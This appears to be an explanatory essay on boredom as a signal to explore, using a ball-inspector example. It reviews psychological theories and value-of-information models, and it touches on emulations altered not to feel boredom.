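# Boredom as a signal to explore and to look for meaningful goals

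## What boredom is, and why anyone would remove it

Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting to do something satisfying but being unable to. Writers have complained of it since at least Seneca, but psychologists gave it little attention until recent decades. Many who now study it think it is useful, and compare it to pain, which makes people pull their hands off hot stoves. If they are right, a mind that never got bored would lack something it needs. But employers have had reason to want to get rid of boredom for as long as there has been repetitive work, and some people who think about copying human minds into software wonder whether the copies could do without it.

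Boredom is easy to see in repetitive work. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911) described women who inspected steel balls for bicycles. By his account, each woman laid a row of balls on the back of her left hand, in the crease between two fingers, and rolled them over and over under a strong light. She used a magnet in her right hand to pick out any that were dented, soft, scratched or fire-cracked, then started another row. The day lasted ten and a half hours, and Taylor's team found that the women spent a good deal of it talking, half working or doing nothing. Even after the day was cut to eight and a half hours, the women grew "nervous" after about an hour and a half of work.

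Taylor put this down to strain, and he may have been right, since the defects were tiny and the work took close attention. But the inspectors may also have been bored. Each ball looked like the last thousand, and an inspector might keep her eyes on her hand while her thoughts wandered and she wished she could talk, walk about, or do almost anything else. The Association for Psychological Science's *I'm Bored!*, a press release about boredom research, describes a similar scene in a doctor's waiting room, where the clock moves so slowly that it seems broken. Danckert, Mugon and colleagues (2018), in *Boredom*, describe bored people as restless, agitated and "aggressively dissatisfied". They borrow Tolstoy's phrase "a desire for desires" to describe how a bored person badly wants to want something, even though she may not know what she wants to do.

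### The definition

Eastwood, Frischen and colleagues (2012), in *The Unengaged Mind*, compared several older theories of boredom and found one idea common to them. They defined boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity." A pleasant idle hour on a beach does not count, because it is not aversive. Someone who does not care about being engaged is not bored either. People can be unable to engage even when they have plenty to do, as the inspector does, and a student may be bored by a mathematics class that is far too hard for her. The activity also has to be satisfying, so keeping busy is not enough to prevent boredom.

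They then restated the definition in terms of attention. A person is bored when she cannot focus on what a satisfying activity would require, whether that is something in front of her or her own thoughts, and she notices this and blames her surroundings. The inspector is bored in this sense if her mind keeps wandering from the balls, she is aware of it, and she thinks the job is the problem. Blaming the surroundings helps distinguish boredom from depression, in which people tend to blame themselves for not enjoying things.

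Some researchers dispute the part about attention. Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli (2022), in *Same Same but Different*, think that the function of boredom is to make the mind wander, so the definition should not treat mind-wandering as a failure. They also suspect that boredom can change what people do before they notice that they are bored, as when a writer finishes a paragraph and finds himself looking at social media. Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, point to drone operators, who report being bored while paying at least some attention to their screens. On this view, the operators lack the kind of engagement they want. This seems a fair correction to the attentional account, and it is consistent with the short definition, because people can attend to a task and still find no satisfaction in it.

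All of this concerns boredom at a particular moment, which psychologists call state boredom. Trait boredom, or boredom proneness, is a person's lasting tendency to be bored often or intensely. An inspector who is bored at eleven in the morning is experiencing state boredom. If she is also bored at dinner, on Sundays and on holiday, she is probably boredom-prone.

Wolff and colleagues doubt that boredom proneness, the trait, is just the sum of many moments of boredom. Measures of the trait and the state correlate only moderately, and people who score high on proneness do not necessarily get bored faster in a dull situation. Proneness is associated with gambling, depression and breaking pandemic rules, whereas the findings on state boredom are mixed. The standard questionnaire may partly explain this. It asks people whether they sit around with nothing to do, and their answers reflect how badly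 they cope with boredom as well as how easily they get bored. Danckert and colleagues similarly say that people who claim never to be bored probably do get bored but deal with it well. So the troubles of boredom-prone people are weak evidence of harm from the momentary state, which is mostly what an employer would want to remove.

### Apathy, fatigue, frustration and curiosity

Apathy is the condition that outsiders most easily mistake for boredom. It is a loss of self-started, goal-directed action, without a frustrated wish to be engaged. Danckert and Elpidorou give the example of a couch potato, who is often called bored but is apathetic if he is content to lie there. A bored man would be flicking through channels and getting annoyed. An apathetic person has lost interest in nearly everything, whereas a bored person has lost interest only in what is in front of her.

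Psychologists have not always separated boredom from apathy. A psychoanalyst in the 1950s divided boredom into an agitated and an apathetic kind, and Danckert used that division for a time before deciding that "apathetic boredom" was simply apathy. In *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders*, Gurrieri, Gambini and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the two, but they warn that boredom and apathy overlap considerably in practice, and that the evidence for separating them comes largely from questionnaires that people filled in only once. The distinction is still worth keeping, because someone who proposes to remove boredom presumably hopes for a contented worker but might get an apathetic one, as happens in an extreme form after certain brain injuries.

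Fatigue usually makes people want to rest, while boredom makes them want to do something different. Taylor's remedy for his nervous inspectors was a compulsory ten-minute break after every hour and a quarter, when he encouraged them to leave their seats, walk around and talk. Because the break combined rest with a change, it could not show which of these the women had been missing. A better test would be to offer an inspector a choice between a comfortable chair and a different job. A tired inspector would take the chair, while a bored one might well take the job, even if it was harder. An inspector may also be both tired and bored. Wolff and colleagues describe a student who usually likes mathematics but is bored on a day when she is too tired to follow it, and Danckert and colleagues found that people who read a dull passage about soil became both sleepier and more restless.

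Frustration requires a blocked goal. A passenger whose flight is late knows what she wants and cannot have it, and she may be frustrated for hours without being bored. In one experiment that Wolff and colleagues cite, players grew more frustrated and less bored as a game got harder. A bored person who has no way out feels both, because ending the boredom becomes a goal that her circumstances block.

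Curiosity is harder to separate from boredom, because both lead people to look for something new. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, compare boredom to hunger, which almost any food will satisfy, and curiosity to an appetite for something in particular. Their example is a patient leafing through a magazine in a waiting room. She is curious if she turned to a page because a headline on the cover intrigued her, and bored if any magazine would have done. An observer could not tell which, and this is a problem for experiments that infer boredom from behavior. Seiler and Dan also hold that nobody can be in both states at once, since boredom is unpleasant and curiosity is pleasant, but a person can pass quickly between them. The patient might pick up the magazine out of boredom and be curious by the second page.

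### Staying put and looking elsewhere

Much of the argument over boredom uses terms from the study of decisions. Exploitation means continuing with the option already known to be best. Exploration means trying other options to learn whether they are better, usually by giving something up in the short term. Suppose the ball inspector has heard that there is work in the packing room next door. She exploits if she stays at the bench she knows, and explores if she spends a week packing. She will be slow at packing at first and may lose wages, but afterwards she will know which job suits her. The better job may be the one that gives her more money, more interest, or more of whatever else she wants from her work.

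Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative she gives up by continuing with what she is doing. For an hour at the bench, that is the value of the hour she could have spent in the packing room, even though nothing about the bench has changed. If she has never tried packing, she can only guess at that value and would have to explore to find out.

Danckert and Elpidorou describe an experiment in which some people sat alone with their thoughts in an empty room. Others did the same in a room that held, among other things, a half-finished Lego puzzle they were told not to touch. People in the room with the puzzle reported more boredom, so how boring it is to do nothing seems to depend partly on what else is in the room. One explanation is that they gave up more by sitting still, because there was something better to do within reach. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest another, that the puzzle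 raised people's expectations and then disappointed them.

### Why an employer would want workers who never tire of a task

Employers may worry that bored people work badly. In *Boredom in the Workplace*, Cummings and colleagues (2016) reviewed research that ties boredom closely to vigilance and task performance. They expected automation to make boredom a bigger problem for motivation and staff retention.

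*It's so boring* (Wihler, Hülsheger and colleagues, 2021) followed 174 workers at a Mexican company that processes discount coupons for American retailers. They scan each coupon and check that the system has counted and sorted it correctly, usually in under a minute. The workers who found the job more boring were less satisfied with it and thought more about quitting. Over the following four months they also made slightly more errors, though this link was weak, and they did not process reliably fewer coupons. The questionnaire asked whether the work was "routine" and "monotonous" as well as "boring", so it may have measured opinions about the job along with boredom. Taken at face value, the results suggest that this employer would gain more in accuracy and loyalty than in speed if its workers stopped being bored.

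An employer might also look for people who don't find the work boring. For *Psychology and Industrial Efficiency*, the psychologist Hugo Münsterberg (1913) looked for the dullest job in every large factory he visited and talked to whoever did it. One woman had wrapped light bulbs in tissue paper for twelve years, at about 13,000 a day. She told him that the work was really interesting, because she kept wondering how many boxes she could fill before the next pause and no two stretches of packing were quite the same. Other workers, whose jobs looked far more varied, complained bitterly of monotony. Münsterberg concluded that the feeling depends much less on the work than on the person. His evidence is biased toward that conclusion, since anyone who hated wrapping bulbs had presumably left long before the twelfth year. He proposed testing applicants in advance and giving the repetitive jobs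 to those who would not mind them, which could work even if the job itself matters more than he concluded.

An employer of human workers has to find such a person for every place on the line, but an employer of emulations might need only one. An emulation is a software copy of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The technology is hypothetical, though the economist Robin Hanson has forecast an economy that runs on it. A faithful copy of the ball inspector would get bored as she does, and her employer would be paying for computer time while she half worked. A faithful copy of the bulb wrapper might work cheerfully for years, and the employer could run ten thousand of her. The employer could also try to alter the inspector's copy so that she no longer got bored.

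The last option raises the question of what else would be lost along with the boredom. Danckert and Elpidorou touch on this when they ask whether robots should be capable of boredom. They expect that a robot that could get bored would be a less efficient worker but a more independent learner. An employer who only wants balls inspected may find it easy to choose a worker without boredom, though the inspector herself may find the choice harder.

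Whether she would be right depends on what boredom does and what it is worth. There are four main views. The functional view is that boredom exists to signal that a mind is poorly engaged and to push it towards another goal. A more mathematical view treats boredom as a measure of how much a mind stands to gain by looking elsewhere. Some philosophers hold that a need for novelty is itself part of a good life. The fourth view is that a mind can explore perfectly well by means other than boredom.

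These views differ on three questions. The first is whether boredom leads people to better things or only to different ones. The functional view is right only if it leads to better things reasonably often, but the answer matters less to someone who values novelty for its own sake. The second is what a person loses if she is never bored, and here there is evidence from patients as well as arguments. The third is whether something else, such as curiosity or a deliberate habit of checking the alternatives, could serve the same purpose. If it could, an employer might remove the inspector's boredom without harming her judgement.

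## The view that boredom tells us to change goals

Psychologists who think emotions are useful generally describe them as keeping track of goals. People are happy when they reach a goal and sad when they have lost it for good. They are angry when something blocks a goal they could still reach, and anxious when something threatens it. Bench and Lench (2013), in *On the Function of Boredom*, pointed out that this explains how people pursue the goals they have but, except in cases of extreme sadness, not when they will drop one goal for another, which people do all the time. They proposed that boredom makes people switch.

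### How a goal wears out

Their argument starts from the fact that emotions fade. Someone who gets a balloon is happy for a short while, and someone who has just married is happy for longer, but both feelings weaken. They think emotions have to fade, because a person who stayed delighted or furious about one goal forever would have no reason to pursue any other. They also take the fading as a sign that she has less to gain by persisting. Boredom then sets in and makes her want a change. Honeymooners get bored with lounging about and talking to one person, and go back to work. A driver stuck in traffic behind an accident is angry at first because he is late. As the anger fades he gets bored, and when he passes the accident he stares at it.

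The ball inspector fits this pattern fairly well. On her first morning she may be nervous about missing a crack and pleased when she finds one. After some weeks no ball makes her feel much, and she is bored. But her wage hasn't changed. Her feelings may have faded only because she is used to the work, while the work is worth as much to her as before. Bench and Lench say that a person whose feelings are fading is no longer succeeding or failing at the same rate. This is plausible for someone learning a skill, but less so for someone in a steady job. If boredom follows fading feelings, it will sometimes push people to leave things that are still worth doing.

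A signal that is often wrong can still be worth having if people would miss more without it. Bench and Lench give the example of a violent river that nobody has crossed. Crossing it is dangerous, but nobody knows what is on the other side until someone tries. They accept that boredom can push people towards things that feel bad or do harm, such as high-stakes gambling. On their account, a bored person wants something different from what she has, so someone who is bored by a funny film may want a sad one.

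Bench and Lench also expect boredom to rouse the body for action. In two experiments they cite, people did dull tasks such as writing the letters "cd" over and over, and greater boredom went with signs of arousal such as a faster heart rate. Other studies have found low arousal in bored people, but Bench and Lench suspect that those researchers confused boredom with apathy.

### Informing and pushing

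In *Boredom and Cognitive Engagement*, the philosopher Elpidorou defends a version of the functional view that does not depend on fading emotions. He thinks that boredom makes a person aware that she is poorly engaged and motivates her to do something about it. Fear also makes people aware of a problem and motivates them to act, so he has to explain what boredom in particular is about. He says that a person is satisfactorily engaged when she can pay attention to what she is doing and finds the mental effort acceptable. The inspector may be unable to keep her attention on the balls, or she may keep it there but feel that they are not worth the effort. How much effort she finds acceptable depends partly on the value of what she could be doing instead.

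The push to change goals comes partly from the unpleasantness of boredom, partly from the mind wandering to things the person would rather be doing, and partly from the sense that time is dragging. Bench and Lench describe an experiment in which people worked at a task for twenty minutes in front of a rigged clock. It showed some people that ten minutes had passed and others that thirty had. Those who saw ten minutes reported more boredom, apparently because they felt that more time had gone by and put the difference down to boredom. So people can be wrong about how bored they are, or at least a misleading clock can change how bored they think they are.

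Elpidorou thinks boredom can end without a new goal. A bored person can also think differently about her task, or make a game of it, as the woman who wrapped light bulbs did. He expects people to try this when they cannot leave or have a strong reason to stay. If it does not work, as may happen on a long shift, they stay bored until the situation changes or the boredom gives way to apathy, despair, resignation or depression. An employer whose inspectors have stopped being bored should therefore check whether they have become interested or have given up.

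Some people stay bored even though they are free to do something else. Elpidorou calls this a malfunction and suggests that boredom proneness may be the same malfunction repeated. The person may expect too much of every activity, or she may know what she should do but be unable to start. In support, he cites research in which people who readily start and keep up goal-directed activity scored lower on boredom proneness.

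*The Nature and Value of Boredom*, a handbook chapter by Elpidorou, separates a weak functional view of boredom from a strong one. On the weak view, boredom causes changes in body, mind and behavior that tend to alter how a person engages with her surroundings. On the strong view, any state that does this is boredom, and no other state is. Oddly, this means that if an employer replaced the inspector's boredom with something else that did the whole job of moving her on when she is poorly engaged, the replacement would be boredom too. The weak view lets us ask whether a different state could do the same job, which seems the more useful question.

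### Different causes and different remedies

In *Boring thoughts and bored minds*, Westgate and Wilson (2018) present the Meaning and Attentional Components model, which traces boredom to two kinds of mismatch. The first occurs when an activity demands too little or too much of a person's mental resources. The second occurs when the activity doesn't fit the goals she values, or when she has no valued goals at all. Either mismatch is enough to make her bored, and both can occur together.

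Suppose the inspector is experienced and her work is so easy that the balls take up only a fraction of her attention. She could make it harder by racing against the clock, or fill the rest of her attention by talking to her neighbor. Now suppose she is new and tired, and the cracks are very small. The work is too hard for her, and racing or talking would make things worse. She needs sleep, practice, a slower pace or a quieter room.

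In a third case the work suits her abilities and she can attend to every ball, but she sees no point in it. Changing the difficulty would not help much. She needs a reason to care, perhaps that a cracked ball could ruin someone's bicycle, or that good inspectors get promoted to a job she wants. If she finds none, she should probably look for other work. If the job is also too easy, she needs harder work as well as a reason to care.

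She might call herself bored in all of these cases, but giving every inspector a radio would help some and hinder others. A new job could solve problems with both attention and meaning, but only if it suited her. The tired novice would be no better off in an even harder job.

Some of the evidence that boredom has two separate causes comes from ratings. Across 14 studies, 1,364 people did activities ranging from directing simulated air traffic to trying to enjoy their own thoughts. They rated on nine-point scales how bored they were, how much trouble they had concentrating, and how meaningful the activity felt. Trouble concentrating and lack of meaning predicted boredom about equally well and were not closely related to each other. People who had both problems were the most bored. But these ratings cannot establish causation, since a person might call a task meaningless because she is bored.

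Experiments are better evidence. In one, people did the same mundane task with or without earning a donation to charity. Those who earned no donation found the task less meaningful and were more bored. To test the role of attention, the researchers had people do ten minutes of simulated air-traffic control. People were most bored when they found it too easy or too hard, whereas their frustration rose with difficulty. The pattern was similar when the researchers set the difficulty themselves. In the experiment that Wolff and colleagues cite, players may have become less bored as their game got harder because it never got too hard for them to stay attentive. In her doctoral thesis, *Why Boredom is Interesting*, Westgate (2018) also concludes that lack of meaning and failure of attention each lead to boredom, and that attention can fail because a task is too easy or too hard.

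### The search for meaning

*Attention Drifting in and out*, by Tam, van Tilburg and colleagues, describes a line of research that treats boredom as a signal that a task, or even a life, lacks meaning. On this view, boredom drives people to look for something more meaningful, and not just for a change. Wijnand van Tilburg and Eric Igou have done much of this research. In one set of experiments, they induced boredom in some participants and then measured all the participants' willingness to help others, for example by giving to charity. Bored participants were more willing, particularly when they saw the help as highly meaningful. This supports the view, because a person who only wanted a change would have had less reason to care how meaningful the help was. But the participants were only stating intentions, and did not have to act on them.

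The search for meaning can also have bad effects. Bench and Lench report that in other experiments by the same researchers, bored people thought more highly of their own group and treated outsiders more harshly. The proposed explanation is that belonging to a group gives people a sense of meaning. Bored people also turned to nostalgia, apparently for the same reason. If this explanation is correct, a bored person might find meaning in helping a stranger, but she might also find it in being unpleasant to a foreigner, which is hardly a better way to spend her time.

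People also don't necessarily search with care. In *Boredom Increases Impulsiveness*, three studies linked boredom to impulsiveness through a feeling of meaninglessness. In the third, the researchers induced boredom and found that this feeling made people more impulsive, especially those who were more self-aware. Bench and Lench doubt that the search is always for meaning. It would be strange, for example, to say that a driver who stares at a wrecked car is looking for purpose rather than a change.

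### Too little engagement, or too much

Danckert and Elpidorou try to bring these ideas together. They think people want their mental engagement to stay within a certain range, which they call the Goldilocks zone. A person monitors how engaged she is and compares that with how engaged she wants to be. Boredom signals that she has left the zone, and anxiety and frustration may do so too. Novelty, meaning, attention and the available alternatives matter because they affect the comparison. *Cognitive homeostasis*, a thesis on the same theme, compares the process to the way a body keeps its temperature and other conditions steady.

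This helps explain why the same work can bore one person and please another. It also explains why people don't always want novelty. Family dinners are familiar but need not be boring, while experimental art or a talk in a foreign language can be new and very boring. On this account, boredom-prone people may have a narrow zone that few activities fall into, or they may be bad at judging how engaged they are.

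The account can too easily be made to fit any case of boredom. If the inspector's boredom is the only evidence that she wanted more engagement, then her wanting more does not explain her boredom. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest testing the account by changing what people expect before giving them tasks that are more or less repetitive. If the account is right, people who expect an exciting task should be more bored by a repetitive one than people who expect it to be dull. An employer might be tempted to use the same idea to lower the inspector's expectations until inspecting balls met them. She could still get bored, but she might stay contentedly in a job that she had good reason to leave.

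The Boredom Feedback Model of Tam and colleagues also starts from a mismatch, in this case between how engaged a person's attention is and how engaged she wants it to be. When she is bored, her attention shifts to something outside the task, such as the window, to her own thoughts, or back to the task. If it lands on something engaging enough, the boredom ends. Otherwise her attention shifts again, and over time she may become more bored, lose some self-control and grow frustrated. How engaging something must be depends on the circumstances. Doodling on scrap paper may be enough in a meeting, but not when plenty of entertainment is available.

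Westgate and Wilson think a task can fully hold a person's attention and still bore her because it is meaningless. Tam and colleagues disagree, and point to many studies in which lapses of attention went with boredom. They concede that this does not settle the matter, since boring situations might typically lack both meaning and attention even if the lack of either would be enough to cause boredom. The charity experiment would be decisive only if people who earned nothing for charity had attended as closely as the others, and people may well concentrate less on a task when they see no point in it.

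### Boredom in animals

If boredom evolved because it was useful, it probably did not begin with humans. Wolff and colleagues suggest that it evolved to drive exploration, which other animals need as much as people do. Elpidorou cites several researchers who argue that animals get bored, among them Meagher and Mason, who studied caged mink in 2012. He thinks a functional definition is especially useful for studying animals because they cannot fill in questionnaires. Researchers can put an animal in a situation that seems boring and watch whether the animal tries to change it. A bored animal should try to get away or find something else to do, while an apathetic one should do neither. This behavior can be compared with human boredom even if the animal's brain is not much like ours.

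Bench and Lench cite a finding that under-stimulated rats run faster as indirect support for the idea that boredom prepares the body for action. This is weak evidence by itself. Rats with little to do may run faster only because they are rested, and the finding does not show that they were looking for anything.

Good evidence that animals get bored would also count against the view that meaning is essential to boredom, since a mink presumably doesn't think about whether its life has a purpose. Elpidorou concludes that if animals get bored, the search for meaning cannot be the only thing that drives bored creatures to act. Boredom in humans might still often take the form of a search for meaning.

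### Whether boredom is only a by-product

A skeptic may say that boredom has no function. Early attentional theories, as Tam and colleagues describe them, treated boredom as the unpleasant result of struggling to keep one's attention on something, and perhaps it is nothing more. Boredom would then be a by-product, like the thumping sound the heart makes as it pumps blood, which does not help move the blood. The inspector may struggle to watch the balls and feel bad about it, but turn to other things because her attention failed, not because she felt bad.

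Laboratory studies of long watch-keeping tasks do not settle this. Over about ninety minutes, people report more boredom and perform worse, but as Bench and Lench point out, the same task both bores them and measures their performance. Danckert and Elpidorou describe a study that tried to find out which comes first by comparing people's boredom with their errors at different stages of a task. At the start, the two were unrelated. After the first block of trials they were correlated, which suggests that lapses of attention had led to boredom. In later blocks, people who had been more bored made more errors. So lapses seem to cause boredom, which seems to cause further lapses. The skeptic is right about the first effect. The second suggests that boredom has effects of its own, but it does not show that they are useful. An inspector who gets bored and misses a crack is better off only if her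 attention has gone to something more worthwhile.

A better reply is that people also get bored when they are not doing anything in particular, and so are not struggling to concentrate on a task. The charity experiment also suggests that boredom depends on what a task is worth, and the half-finished Lego puzzle suggests that it depends on what else is available. A useful signal should respond to both. The skeptic could answer that the puzzle distracted people from their own thoughts, and that people who earned nothing for charity did not try as hard to concentrate. These answers are possible, but they require a separate explanation for each case, whereas the functional view explains all of them in much the same way.

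Even if the skeptic is right, boredom may be worth keeping. Elpidorou distinguishes the effects a thing has from the effects that explain why it exists. He argues that boredom regulates engagement, and leaves open whether it evolved to do so. Doctors learn a good deal from heart sounds, even though the heart did not evolve to produce them. Likewise, whatever the origins of boredom, the inspector could take hers as evidence that the job does not suit her, and she would lose that evidence if her employer removed the boredom.

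A more awkward problem is that the functional view is hard to refute. Elpidorou says that a completely apathetic kind of boredom would refute it, because such a state could not motivate anyone to act. But supporters of the view tend to reclassify apathetic boredom as apathy, as Danckert did. Elpidorou also thinks that both high and low arousal could serve boredom's function, since high arousal prepares a person to act and low arousal helps them disengage. Both moves may be correct, but they leave few findings that could count against the view. He admits that the theory was built to fit what researchers already knew, and that its ability to make new predictions still has to be shown.

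### Whether it says what to do next

Elpidorou describes the desire in boredom as "thin". It amounts to the command "Do something else!", with no indication of what. This fits Tolstoy's "desire for desires" and helps explain why boredom can lead to a walk, an absorbing conversation or a reckless bet. Bench and Lench's account is almost as unspecific, since the new thing only has to be different from the old.

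Westgate has some evidence that boredom is more specific than this. In the last study of her thesis, the type of boredom people felt affected whether they preferred interesting or enjoyable activities. In theory, someone with attention to spare should want something interesting that takes effort to make sense of, such as a serious documentary. Someone whose task is too hard should want something easy and familiar, such as a game on her phone. The game will relieve her boredom quickly, but it won't teach her anything that makes the hard task easier.

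These findings are compatible with the view that boredom only pushes people to make a change, while their understanding of its cause might help them choose which change to make. An inspector who realizes that her work is too easy can look for something harder, but one who mistakes work that is too hard for work that is pointless may leave a job she would have enjoyed after another month of practice. Elpidorou makes a similar point about students who are bored by studies that matter to them. They need to change something, but it may be how they study rather than the subject.

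## The view that boredom measures the value of looking elsewhere

If boredom is a signal to do something else, it should get stronger when a person has more to gain by switching. Some researchers who build mathematical models of choice think it does, and they treat boredom as a running estimate of what a person could gain by looking beyond her current task. That estimate can rise even if the task stays as good as ever, which may be why the ball inspector gets bored even though her wage hasn't changed.

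### Effort and the next-best use of a mind

The idea grew out of attempts to explain mental effort. In one old experiment, people multiplied four-digit numbers for days, found it increasingly hard, and got worse at it. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) question the popular explanation that hard thinking uses up some fuel in the brain, perhaps glucose. They point out that seeing takes a great deal of glucose, so on this theory recognizing faces should be more tiring than multiplying.

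Kurzban and Myers (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, proposed that effort is a feeling of opportunity cost. The parts of the mind that do multiplication can do only a few things at once, so someone multiplying numbers can't also use them to plan her evening or daydream. The more those other uses are worth, the more effort the multiplication seems to take, and the less of her mind she gives to it. *When do we experience effort?* quotes their definition of effort as "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of continuing a task.

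In *Can tasks be inherently boring?*, Charney objects that this view has the explanation backwards. He imagines Peter, who finds chess dull and gives up after ten minutes. Charney thinks Peter would rather be doing almost anything else because chess bores him. He also compares watching the second hand of a clock for three hours with flying a simulated spacecraft for the same time and pay. Both mean giving up the same other activities, yet watching the clock is far more boring. So a theory of boredom has to take account of what the present task offers as well as the alternatives.

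Another objection is that the theory doesn't explain why tasks get harder to bear over time. Kurzban and his co-authors suggested that a bias towards new tasks protects people from putting too much into tasks they overrate. Cohen and Saling replied that people are no more likely to overrate their current task than the alternatives. If so, the theory still doesn't explain why the opportunity cost keeps rising as someone repeats a task.

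### Reward plus information

Agrawal and colleagues try to fill both gaps. They say that an action can be worth doing for what it pays and also for what it teaches:

total worth = expected reward + value of information

The expected reward is what a person expects to get from the action, given what she knows now. The value of information is the expected gain in later reward from what she learns by taking the action. Someone might try a new restaurant even though she expects a slightly worse meal than at her usual one, because if the food is excellent she can go back for years.

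The value of information is the product of two factors:

value of information = gain × need

Gain is how much learning something would improve her later choice, on average. If she would go back to her usual restaurant whatever the new one was like, the gain is zero. Need is the number of times she expects to use what she has learned, with occasions further in the future counting for less. If she is leaving town tomorrow, the need is close to zero, however good the new restaurant is.

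In the simplest version of the theory, boredom is the value of information of the most informative alternative minus that of the present task. If the inspector has nothing more to learn from steel balls and a great deal to learn in the packing room, she should be very bored. This accounts for Charney's clock and spacecraft, because someone piloting the spacecraft learns something and someone watching the clock doesn't.

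It is less clear whether boredom should depend on reward too. Agrawal and colleagues also describe an agent as bored when the total value of its task, including reward, is lower than what it could get elsewhere. They need this broader definition to explain the charity experiment, because the donation made the task more rewarding but no more informative. But under this definition, the inspector would be bored whenever she knew of a better-paid job, even though she might only be envious. They seem to think that reward and information both affect how bored she is, but that she gets more bored as the hours pass because the value of information changes.

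### A worked example

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the theory with a choice between two options, one whose value is steady and one whose value drifts. In a simplified version, a day at the inspector's bench, task A, is always worth 1 to her. A day in the packing room, task B, was worth 0 when she last tried it. Each day since then, its value has gone up or down by 1, with equal chances, as supervisors come and go and the stove breaks or gets mended. She can find out its current value only by spending a day there. This version also assumes that the value stays fixed once she has looked, which keeps the calculation short.

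The packing room's expected reward is still 0, since it is as likely to have got worse as better. A day spent looking there therefore lowers her expected reward for that day by 1. But she may find that packing is now better than the bench, and then she can stay. If it is worse, she can go back.

After two days there is a 1/4 chance that the packing room has gone up twice and is worth 2, which is 1 more than the bench. Otherwise it is worth 0 or −2, and she would go back to the bench. Counting only the cases in which packing is better, the expected gain over the bench is 1/4 × 1, or 0.25 a day. After four days there is a 1/16 chance that packing is worth 4 and a 4/16 chance that it is worth 2, so the expected gain rises to 1/16 × 3 + 4/16 × 1, or about 0.44 a day.

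This excess is the gain. If she has three working days left after the look, the need is 3, and the value of information is three times the gain. The last column shows this value minus the cost of the look.

| Days since she last looked | Chance that packing is now better | Gain per day | Value of information | What looking is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.44 | 1.31 | +0.31 |
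| 10 | 38% | 0.85 | 2.56 | +1.56 |

She learns nothing at the bench, so its value of information is zero, and in the simplest version of the theory the fourth column is her boredom. Her boredom more than triples between the second day and the tenth, although the bench pays the same and the packing room is on average no better than before. It rises only because she has become less sure what the packing room is like. That uncertainty makes trying the room more valuable, because she can stay if it turns out to be good and leave if it turns out to be bad. This answers Cohen and Saling, because it shows that the opportunity cost can rise with time even if she doesn't overrate the bench.

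Suppose she hasn't looked after ten days and never does. She will earn 4 over the last four days, whereas she could expect 5.56 if she looked. There is about a one in six chance that packing will by then be worth 4 a day or more, in which case she would have earned at least 16 by looking. She will never find out what she missed, because her pay at the bench doesn't depend on what packing is worth.

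Even after ten days, though, she is more likely than not to find that packing is no better. Looking is worthwhile because the rare large improvements make up for the frequent small losses. So boredom may be a good reason to look elsewhere even if bored people usually find nothing better. To judge whether it is, we would need to know how much they gain when they find something better and how much they lose when they don't.

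She loses little from the failures here because she can return to the bench. If her employer gave her place to someone else and she had to stay in the packing room, she could expect to earn nothing over those four days instead of 4. Boredom is therefore much safer when it leads people to look around than when it makes them resign.

In the original version, the drifting option keeps changing after the agent inspects it, and there is no last trial. Each later trial counts for nine-tenths of the one before, so all the future trials together count as much as nine current ones. Agrawal and colleagues leave out the value of what the agent might learn from further looks. Even so, the drifting option eventually becomes the better choice while its expected reward is still lower.

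### Why easy tasks and noise are both boring

Repeating a completely predictable task can't change anyone's choices, so the gain is zero. The gain is also zero if the results are pure noise. Someone guessing numbers that a machine picks at random will keep being surprised, but no number will help her guess the next one. In an experiment that Agrawal and colleagues cite, people who guessed numbers were least bored when the numbers followed a pattern they could learn.

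The inspector's work has something of both. She knows the routine perfectly, but she can't predict whether the next ball will be cracked. Finding a crack doesn't change how she handles the following ball, so the results are uncertain but not informative, at least to her. The factory needs to know which balls are cracked, but it pays her the same whatever she finds.

*Boredom as information processing* (Danckert and Gopal, 2024) traces a similar idea back to the sociologist Orin Klapp, who argued in 1986 that people get bored both when information repeats itself and when there is too much of it to make sense of. The paper also describes an experiment in which people played rock, paper, scissors against a computer that made them either win or lose every time. The players were most bored when they felt they had either very little control or a great deal. This fits the theory too, since someone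 who always wins or always loses learns little from the next round.

Boredom with tasks that are merely too hard is more difficult to explain. A new inspector who keeps missing cracks may have a lot to learn, so if only information mattered, she should be fascinated. Agrawal and colleagues say that she is bored because she rarely succeeds, which makes the expected reward low. Here too, they need reward as well as information to explain boredom.

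She may not want to explore next, either. Danckert and Gopal suggest that people who face too much noise want to retreat to something familiar. She will learn almost nothing from a game she has played a thousand times, but it may be what she wants after a morning of failure. If they are right, boredom with a task that is too hard measures the appeal of an easier task better than it measures the value of learning something new.

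### Time left, and leaving a patch

Need grows with the time a person has left to use what she learns. In the worked example, looking after only two days isn't worthwhile with three days left, because it gains 0.75 and loses 1. With ten days left, it gains 2.5 for the same loss. Agrawal and colleagues used the same reasoning to reproduce an earlier finding that people explore more when they have more choices ahead of them. If boredom follows the value of exploring, a young inspector should be more bored at the bench than one who retires on Friday, even if they know equally little about the packing room.

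Ecologists have a related rule for animals looking for food, called the marginal value theorem. A bird in a berry bush finds berries quickly at first and then more slowly. It should leave when its rate of finding them falls to the rate it could expect elsewhere, allowing for the time spent flying. This usually means leaving before the bush is empty. Many animals come close to following this rule.

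Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem*, apply a similar rule to information. They compare life to apple-picking, where people learn about both the individual trees and the orchard. In their model, an agent visits a series of patches. The longer it stays in one, the better it can predict what happens there, and better predictions earn it more. But it learns less from each new observation than from the one before, and it would learn more about patches in general by moving to a new one.

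Information can run out while reward is still going up. In simulations, an agent that left patches early learned about the whole environment faster than one that stayed to collect every reward, and under some settings it also earned more reward in total. This view differs from Bench and Lench's account, in which boredom sets in as a person's emotions about a goal fade. An apprentice who is getting better at her job every week might still benefit from trying another workshop, if what she learned there would help her in every later job.

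The model also implies that people should become more willing to stay as the end approaches, as players did in a game that Geana and colleagues built to test it. If boredom simply increased with time on a task, people should instead become less willing to stay.

### How fatigue differs from boredom

Agrawal and colleagues explain fatigue in much the same way as boredom. They think fatigue signals the value of rest, and that rest is valuable because it lets the mind go over what it already knows. For example, someone who knows all the rules of chess may still have a lot to work out about which moves are good, and she can do this by thinking, without seeing another game.

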